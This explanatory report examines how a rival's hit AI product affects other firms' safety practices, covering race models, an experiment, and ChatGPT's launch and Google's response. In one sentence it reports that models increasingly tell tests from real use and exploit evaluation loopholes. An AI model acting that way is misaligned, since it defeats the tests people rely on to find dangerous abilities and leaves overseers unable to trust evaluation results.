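# How hit AI products change the safety practices of rival firms

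## What a safety norm is and how to tell that it moved

In the AI industry, a safety norm, or baseline, is the set of safeguards that competing firms treat as the minimum before and after releasing a given type of product. For chatbots, the baseline might include letting outside experts test a new model for a few weeks, keeping young children off the service, and publishing test results on launch day. Because the norm is shared, a company that drops outside testing while its rivals keep it has fallen below the baseline without moving it. The baseline moves if the rivals drop outside testing too.

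A safety norm can start as a voluntary practice and become law. One example is the safety framework, a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model proves dangerous. In the opening findings of California's AI transparency law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators note that the major developers already published these frameworks voluntarily. The law then required large developers to publish one and comply with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but found that most risk management was still voluntary. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that industry practice becomes the baseline where a technology is too new to have a mature standard, which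 means that whatever the leading firms do counts as normal.

That gives a popular product a good deal of influence. A hit product is a consumer AI product that gains users fast enough to make rivals change their plans, as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT did after November 2022. A fast follower is a firm that releases its own version soon afterwards. It is not necessarily careless, since it can learn from the first firm's mistakes. A wave consists of the hit, its imitations, and the public and legal response to them. Many waves include a rollback, in which a firm withdraws or restricts a feature after release. A cancellation before launch does not count as a rollback. For example, OpenAI dropped a planned model before releasing it, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

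### What happens before and around a launch

Pre-launch testing is meant to find out what a model will do wrong before the public does. Staff and outside specialists try to get the model to produce harmful output, which is called red-teaming, and give it fixed tests of dangerous skills such as laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's next steps. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold that poses risks, and a Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how well. An internal advisory group reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

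Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even a longer, thorough review can miss a dangerous ability.

Staged release is partly an answer to that problem. The developer first gives access to a few users, then to more as it finds and fixes problems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places it second on a scale of six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains, a developer that hosts the model for a few selected customers can update or shut down every instance with little disruption, and any flaw that surfaces will probably hurt fewer people.

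A safety norm also requires a firm to give something up. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) relays an account from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

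A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests and known risks. It developed from the model card, a document about a single model that dates from 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the finished product, including its data and surrounding software, and not just in the model. California's law accepts either a model card or a system card.

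### Four things an outsider can observe

Outsiders can't directly observe a company's safety standards weakening, but in each wave they can look at the time between the hit and the imitation, the review steps before launch, the permissions and defaults at launch, and the safety documents the firm publishes.

Time is the easiest of these to measure but, on its own, the weakest evidence. A rival that releases a product six weeks after a competitor's hit may have skipped tests, or it may have already finished the product and lacked only a reason to release it. A better comparison is with the time the same firm spent on earlier products of the same kind.

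Review steps are harder to see but more relevant. It matters which tests the firm ran, for how long, and whether the testers could stop the launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, so a company could shorten one review and leave the others alone. Reviewers' real power is mostly visible when they use it. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) cites courtroom testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed.

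Permissions and defaults cover what the product may do, and for whom, when a user first opens it. They include whether a 14-year-old can sign up and whether a software agent may spend money without asking. They also include whether a video generator may use a person's face unless that person objects (an opt-out rule) or only if that person agrees (an opt-in rule). A firm can make its product laxer by changing one of these settings, even if it keeps running all the same tests. Anyone with an account can check many of the settings, which helps researchers.

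Documents are useful for reconstructing a rush to release because they have dates. Since the start of 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers face less stringent reporting requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so a small company could lawfully release a surprise hit with fairly little documentation.

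In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used public documents to show a gap between OpenAI's safety commitments and its practice. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the group's complaint. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, anyone could have found the gap without an inside source.

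Safety documents differ too much in type and content for a count of them to show whether a norm moved. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists both full system cards and addenda, such as the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum to the Astra card. An addendum might reflect less testing or just a smaller change to the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also notes how testers drew out a model's abilities and whether they used human experts as a baseline, which is about the level of detail needed to tell a rushed test from a careful one.

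### A dip or a ratchet

Firm A, an invented company, reviews each new image generator for 12 weeks. Its two main rivals do roughly the same. In January one of them has a hit. Firm A cuts its review to 4 weeks and launches in March.

In March, it is too early to tell whether the norm has moved, because all anyone knows is that Firm A cut two thirds of its review. To judge that, we also need to know how long Firm A spends reviewing its next comparable product, about a year later, and what its rivals have done by then.

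| Outcome | Meaning | Firm A's review a year later | Rivals' reviews a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary dip | The firm later reverses the weakening | 12 weeks | 12 and 11 weeks |
| Downward ratchet | The weakening outlasts the rush | 4 weeks | 5 and 4 weeks |
| Upward ratchet | A strengthening spreads to rivals and lasts | 16 weeks | 15 and 14 weeks |

A safety norm could rise even after a firm shortens its review. This would most likely happen if the 4-week review misses something, a scandal or lawsuit follows, and the firm adds checks that it never had before.

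Real figures will be messier. If Firm A's review had gone back up to 8 weeks, the firm would have regained half of what it cut, and the missing 4 weeks would still be a downward ratchet, though a smaller one. If the review had risen to 16 weeks while both rivals stayed at 12, Firm A would have become more careful, but the industry norm would not have moved. Weeks are also a crude measure, since a review that drops from 12 weeks to 4 because software now runs the same tests faster is no weaker.

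The distinction matters most when the next hit product appears. Suppose Firm A again cuts its review time by two thirds. If the first cut was a temporary dip and reviews had returned to 12 weeks, the second cut shortens them to 4 weeks, but if the first cut was a downward ratchet, the second shortens them from 4 weeks to about nine days.

Barkett and colleagues describe what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion in the seals of its booster rockets, but each flight that survived counted as further proof of safety. Eventually those urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Similarly, when a 4-week review ends without a scandal, the people who ran it see that as fair evidence that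 4 weeks is enough.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Some safeguards protect people from everyday harms such as fake sexual images of them, encouragement of self-harm, and fraud. Others guard against catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, or against loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its developer or user cannot stop. California's law addresses catastrophic risks, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. An image generator that made fake nude images of ten thousand people, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

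Protections against catastrophe and protections against everyday harm can move in opposite directions because different things cause them to change. Protections against catastrophe tend to depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced stronger safeguards because the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Protections against everyday harm are largely product features such as filters, age checks and default settings. Users experience them as refusals and delays, so a firm trying to win users back from a rival has a reason to loosen them. The same company could, without being inconsistent, tighten its defences against hackers and relax its filter on sexual images in the same month.

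Firms also document their safety practices unevenly. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, audited the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all. The paper rightly warns that a missing document does not mean missing safeguards, but it does leave outsiders with little to compare from one year to the next. Outcomes are also hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues found it well documented that AI-made scams and non-consensual intimate images occur, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

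### Why order in time does not prove cause

A firm that weakens a safeguard soon after a rival's hit may not be reacting to the hit. It may have planned the change months earlier, or the cause might equally be a new law, a new chief executive or a cheaper way of testing. In the Astra case, OpenAI tightened its safeguards in September 2026 and gave its own model's skill at hacking as the reason. If a rival had released a celebrated product that August, someone would surely have credited that product with the change.

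Theory cannot settle the matter in advance either. Formal models of technology races show how competition can erode safety, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that how well they apply to real development depends on their assumptions. Liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliability can all change the result, so each case needs its own evidence of competition's effect. Useful evidence would include a schedule from before the hit product's release that allowed for a longer review, a memo that names the rival, or a similar firm that faced no such rival and changed nothing.

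Claims that safety norms have improved need the same scrutiny. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", and in the post that Constantin covers, he wrote that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He is claiming that norms can ratchet upward. The Mythos delay is decent evidence that Anthropic held back, but not yet that any other firm did so because of Anthropic.

### Which evidence weighs most

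Regulators' orders and firms' own documents deserve the most weight, followed by leaked papers and then anonymous accounts. A regulator can often demand records that a company would rather keep private, and the company can contest the findings. Sworn testimony like Kolter's deserves similar weight because lying under oath is a crime.

A company's own documents are the best source on what it promised or admitted, but a much poorer source on how well it did. An admission that embarrasses the company is more credible than a boast. California's law makes company statements about catastrophic risk somewhat more reliable by forbidding materially false or misleading ones, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. It has no matching rule for statements about sexual images or self-harm.

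Leaked documents can be franker because they were written for colleagues. But the leaker chooses which pages to release, and a draft may never have become policy. Anonymous accounts are the weakest evidence because readers cannot judge what the speaker saw or wanted. Sometimes they are the only evidence, particularly on whether managers rushed a test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which argues that competition is driving a race to the bottom, cites a 2024 *Washington Post* story based on OpenAI employees' accounts and a 2025 CNBC story based on experts' views. Such reports are a good reason to look for a dated document, but without one they are a weak basis for concluding that a norm moved.

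The best-documented waves will tend to be the ones that went wrong, and no ranking removes that bias. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters for the quality of the records. One was the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing made by hurriedly modifying an existing airliner after its rival Airbus announced the A320neo. Much is known about those decisions because of two crashes and a Congressional investigation. Companies that have had no disaster keep records of such decisions to themselves.

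## Why a rival's success might lower or raise safeguards

Long before ChatGPT, researchers worried that competition would push AI developers to cut corners on safety. Much of this work dealt with a race to build one enormously powerful AI, so not all of its conclusions apply to hit products. But it describes how one firm's progress could make another less careful, and when it wouldn't.

### Trading safety for speed

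*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety slows the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

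In a simple model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

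Suppose that no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster. With n teams, each wins one time in n, so the more rivals a team has, the less that extra danger weighs in its decision. If every team responds to the others as well as it can, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (total safety). Here μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety cuts in deciding who wins, and e measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams would take every precaution, but five would each choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

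Better information makes things worse. For the same μ and e, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2. Halving e would lower the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams also lowers the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take such risks.

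A hit product gives firms information about who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that the race is close makes both the leader and the followers less careful. But the model has a single finish line, whereas a firm that releases its chatbot two months late can still win users with the next version. The model also leaves out the customers, courts and regulators that the firm has to deal with in the meantime.

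### When safety pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from getting to market quickly. The explanation they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that most people accept.

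AI companies have the same three incentives, but weaker ones. Markets reward safety when buyers can tell which product is safer and care about the difference. Liability works when courts can trace a harm to a company and make it pay. Regulation works when officials understand the technology well enough to set sensible rules and companies can't escape them by moving elsewhere. Even with all three in place, competition can reduce spending on safety, because time matters more to a firm when a rival might reach the market first.

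The result is a collective action problem. Every firm might prefer that all of them test carefully, but each expects to lose if it is the only one that does. In its summary of the argument, OpenAI stressed that cooperating means taking proper precautions and does not require firms to stop competing, and that developers are more likely to take these precautions if they trust their competitors to do the same.

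Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make such cooperation easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a firm that holds back alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. A hit product plausibly weakens at least two of these. Once millions of people are signing up with a rival every week, a firm loses more by holding back alone and gains more by rushing out a copy.

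All of this assumes that being first is a large advantage, and the paper acknowledges that it may not be. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the law to become clearer. If those benefits outweigh the leader's head start, a fast follower has much less reason to cut its testing.

### An experiment with 338 players

Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race was scarce until *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

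In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more per round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

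A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every move was Unsafe.

Take a race that ends after five rounds. A player who always chooses Safe takes 5 steps. One who always chooses Unsafe takes 7.5 steps and wins, but faces the maximum risk. Under the experiment's rules, average earnings in units would be:

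| Players' choices in all five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe, each earns | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| One of each, the Unsafe player earns | 100.8 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| One of each, the Safe player earns | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both Unsafe, each earns | 54 | 24 | 6 |

With a 60% maximum, a player does better by playing Safe against a Safe opponent (55 versus 44.8) and far better by playing Unsafe against an Unsafe one (24 versus 3), so the sensible choice depends on the rival. Mutual caution is also fragile, because a player who chooses Unsafe just once takes 5.5 steps instead of 5, at a 12% risk of a setback.

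The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They expected less Unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but from the second round on it averaged 56.4% with the 90% maximum and 55.8% with the 60% maximum. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. In the 10% group, which they added later, Unsafe play was significantly more common, at 64.0%. Risk therefore seemed to matter, but not across the range they had first planned to test.

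Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), an odds ratio of about 1.83. If a player who had just played Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe, that chance would rise to about 65% after the opponent played Unsafe. The preregistered model gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

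The evidence on race position is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26%, but this effect was significant in only one specification (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left a player's first-round choice out of the model (p = 0.113), and in the simpler models the estimate had the opposite sign.

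A game like this can show that people readily match a rival's risks when the incentives favour it, but not that firms do the same. It can't even show that competition caused the Unsafe play, because there was no comparison group without a rival. The players had a few pounds at stake and no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to. Their setbacks hurt nobody else, whereas a fake nude image usually harms someone outside the firm that built the generator. The game also showed players their opponent's last move, clearly labelled. A company can see when its rival launched and with what default settings, but it rarely knows which tests the rival skipped. If the matching carries over to firms at all, it should be strongest for the choices they can see.

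### Newer models of the race

Economists returned to the subject in 2026, focusing mostly on catastrophic risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons for labs to hurry. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds, even though a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. In Gan's example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario as inputs, so these figures are not forecasts.

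The model's results for a single lab slowing down are more useful for judging hit products. If one lab drops to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only partway, and the industry gets 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. If every lab must instead raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs race harder on research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share under the common rule, it would fall to 4.1%.

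Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, but they are more hopeful about restraint. If one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of their work. The commitment has to be convincing because a promise that the firm can drop next quarter gives rivals little reason to slow down.

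*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which firms respond to current positions rather than past conduct. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead while the follower catches up. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Trust plays a similar role in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms with a moderate amount of trust may either stop immediately or race to disaster.

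*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. This runs against Armstrong and colleagues' finding on information. The results probably differ because in Armstrong's older model each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut safety. When firms compete repeatedly, seeing each other's capabilities also makes cheating less attractive. Consumer AI, with a new release every few weeks, looks much more like the repeated game.

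The newer models also fit hit products badly because they describe firms that hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin all of them. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the incident may seriously harm its own developer, but rivals keep their profits and may even gain customers. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore unlikely to restrain firms when the harms are everyday ones, and any pressure to raise safeguards has to come from elsewhere.

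### How a hit could raise safeguards

A rival's success might raise safeguards because followers can learn from the leader's mistakes. The first firm to release a new kind of product discovers its problems in public, and a follower can fix them before launch with little effort, but only if they surface in time. A follower that launches six weeks after the hit will know about embarrassing answers and easy ways round the filters, but not about harms that take a year to show, such as emotional dependence on a companion bot. If the leader skips a safeguard and suffers nothing for it, the follower may also conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary. Normalization of deviance can spread from one firm to another in this way.

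Lawsuits could discourage carelessness at every firm, since a judgment against one shows the others what carelessness could cost them. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, expects tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, to be the main way advanced AI is governed until there is stronger regulation before release. An analysis in Lawfare agrees that the threat of judgments and settlements can push developers towards safer practice, but it treats lawsuits as a supplement to regulation and favors regulation if only one is possible.

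The argument fails for very large harms, because no firm can pay more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "judgment proofness". Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $200 million to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The spending would save society $1 billion on average, but the company's own expected liability is only about $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. Lawsuits also do little about harms spread thinly over many people. Kolt (2024) points out that AI developers don't pay for such damage to society, which includes a gradual loss of trust in what people read. Lawsuits should work best where a particular person suffers a serious injury and can show which product caused it.

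Insurance might turn the threat of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. But Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman note in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, published by the policy group Fathom, that insurers can't price AI risk until governments set clear standards for who is liable.

A regulator can solve the collective action problem by imposing the same minimum safeguards on every firm. No company then loses users by being the only careful one, which may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while racing as hard as they can. But the rule has to bind all the serious competitors, take effect before the product has changed into something else, and cover what the firms compete on. Gan applies this test to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but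 contains no penalties and no limits on speed, so in the model it does nothing to slow the race.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need both rules and the machinery to produce and apply them, including registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. Without a regulator, rivals could agree on minimum safeguards among themselves, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter competitors from cooperating on safety, even if their fears are legally unfounded.

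Finally, buyers might reward the firm they trust. This mechanism is the most attractive because it needs no court or official, but it is probably the least reliable for consumer products. Most users can't judge how well a company tested its model, and the buyer may not be the person at risk. For example, someone who wants to make fake nudes of a classmate won't pay extra for a better filter. Trust should matter more where the customer would suffer from a failure and can check for safety, as when a bank gives a software agent access to its accounts.

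### Predictions for the cases

If these arguments are right, the waves since 2022 should have some of the following features:

- Followers match what they can see the leader doing, such as its release timing, age limits and default permissions. Google's response to ChatGPT is an early test.
- Firms that have fallen behind loosen their safeguards more than the leader does. If the leader also loosens its own as the gap closes, that favours the 2013 model, in which a narrow lead makes the front-runner careless.
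- Waves with many followers do more damage to safeguards than waves with one or two.
- Safeguards against everyday harm weaken more than those against catastrophe, because a scandal at one firm doesn't threaten the profits of all.
- Late followers launch with better protections than early ones, but only against problems that had become public by then.
- One firm's voluntary restraint spreads to its rivals only in part, while a rule that binds them all lasts after the rush is over. Some safety frameworks already make a firm's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do, so a rival's laxness could spread through them too.
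- Lasting improvements follow lawsuits or regulators' orders more often than they follow a competitor's good example, and they come sooner where victims are easy to identify.
- Protections for paying customers improve before protections for people who never chose to use the product.

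## ChatGPT and the rush to answer it, November 2022 to mid-2023

Before ChatGPT, the largest technology companies had capable chatbots but mostly kept them from the public. Within six months of its release, Microsoft, Google and Snap had opened their own chatbots to ordinary users. Google's response is the best documented, because reporters obtained slides, recordings and internal messages as well as interviews.

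### What firms held back in 2022

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 *New York Times* report on Communications Today, cites three people who said Google thought Meena too risky to release. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two Google researchers who had built the chatbot, wanted to demonstrate it publicly. Executives replied that it fell short of company standards on safety and fairness, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Digital Trends. Both men quit, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, and Shazeer founded Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Google released a later model, LaMDA, to consumers in August 2022, but only as a limited version in an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen.

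Google gave responsibility as its reason for holding back. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without controls, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* attributes the delay to executives' fears for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion. The two motives are hard to tell apart while nobody has a popular chatbot, because both favor waiting. ChatGPT's success made waiting much riskier for Google's business, but the safety reason for waiting remained because Google's models had not become more accurate as a result.

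Three months before ChatGPT, Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, that changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Few people liked it. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," said Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a January 2023 *Washington Post* report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Meta left BlenderBot up after it made racist comments, but in November 2022 it withdrew Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and sometimes biased output. In 2016, Microsoft had taken down its chatbot Tay in less than a day because users had coaxed it into praising Hitler.

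The baseline for chatbots, then, was to limit access or filter heavily, and to retreat quickly after a scandal. Companies did this more from fear of bad publicity than because of firm rules. Two Google employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023).

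### The image generators came first

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in stages. It began in spring 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added about 1,000 people a week. In July it started inviting a million people from the waitlist. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) explains that by then the company was rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces, blocking likenesses of public figures, and filtering out violent, adult and political images. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data.

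Competitors opened access sooner. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in mid-July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion openly, so anyone could download the model and run it without the company's filters. OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL·E in September. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) attributes the change to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, which the company had developed by watching real users. VentureBeat reported the decision alongside the arrival of more accessible rivals.

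Both explanations fit the dates. OpenAI had widened access steadily since the spring, and opening to everyone was the obvious next stage. It may still have taken that step sooner because of Stable Diffusion, but no memo or earlier schedule has come out to settle the question. OpenAI ended the waitlist without announcing any looser rules on content. Six months of staged release had also given it time to fix problems while the number of users was small, but ChatGPT would have no staged release.

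### A chatbot in 13 days

OpenAI rushed the release of ChatGPT itself, partly because executives worried that a rival might release a chatbot first. In mid-November 2022, the company had nearly finished months of testing on GPT-4, a much stronger model that it planned to release early in 2023. Executives told staff to update an unreleased chatbot built on an older model, and OpenAI launched it 13 days later. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, whose column Picciano (2023) reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. OpenAI declined to comment.

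Anyone who signed up could use ChatGPT for free from the first day. According to the launch post, OpenAI (2022), the company trained the model on human ratings of its answers, which made harmful and false output less common, and ran a separate filter to block some unsafe content. OpenAI also admitted in the post that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior" and asked users to report problems. Roose found that the company deliberately gave ChatGPT more freedom than DALL-E 2 on politics, sex and religion because some executives had come to see the image generator's restrictions as paternalistic.

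OpenAI does not seem to have planned for ChatGPT to be a hit. Internally, the company called it a "low key research preview", according to a *New York Times* newsletter in Barrington Hills Observer (2023). More than a million people had tried it within six days, according to Carpenter (2022) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*.

The most famous figure for ChatGPT's growth is less certain. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported the bank UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly users in January, based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the lower number much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions,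 but even that many users was enough to alarm Google.

### How long each firm took

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| By 22 December | Google declares a "code red" | 22 at most |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and gives it to "trusted testers" | 68 |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches a Bing search engine with a chatbot | 69 |
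| 27 February | Snap gives My AI to paying Snapchat subscribers | 89 |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 |
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot in China | 106 |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public through a waitlist | 111 |
| 30 March | Italy's data protection authority orders a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data | 120 |
| 19 April | Snap begins opening My AI to all users | 140 |
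| 28 April | ChatGPT returns to Italy | 149 |
| 10 May | Google drops Bard's waitlist in most countries | 161 |

These intervals make chatbot development look faster than it was. OpenAI had already planned GPT-4's release date, so GPT-4 was not a response to ChatGPT. Snap built My AI on OpenAI's technology. Google already had LaMDA, and a former engineer, Blake Lemoine, told *The Washington Post* that the company had meant to release it fully by the end of 2022. If Lemoine was right, Google released Bard later than it had originally planned, and was rushing to revive a stalled release.

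Microsoft's plans also predated ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft ethicists had warned that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. The new Bing turned out to run on a version of GPT-4, so the public was using the model five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name. OpenAI's longer preparation of GPT-4 offered limited protection because its largest partner could launch first.

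### Google changes its reviews

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google's agenda changed in nine days, with chief executive Sundar Pichai now wanting a slate of AI products immediately. The staff of Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on product safety. Walker now had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, later told her staff that Walker had said to the council, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Reporters heard a recording of Gennai's account, so it is good evidence of what she told her staff and slightly weaker evidence of Walker's exact words.

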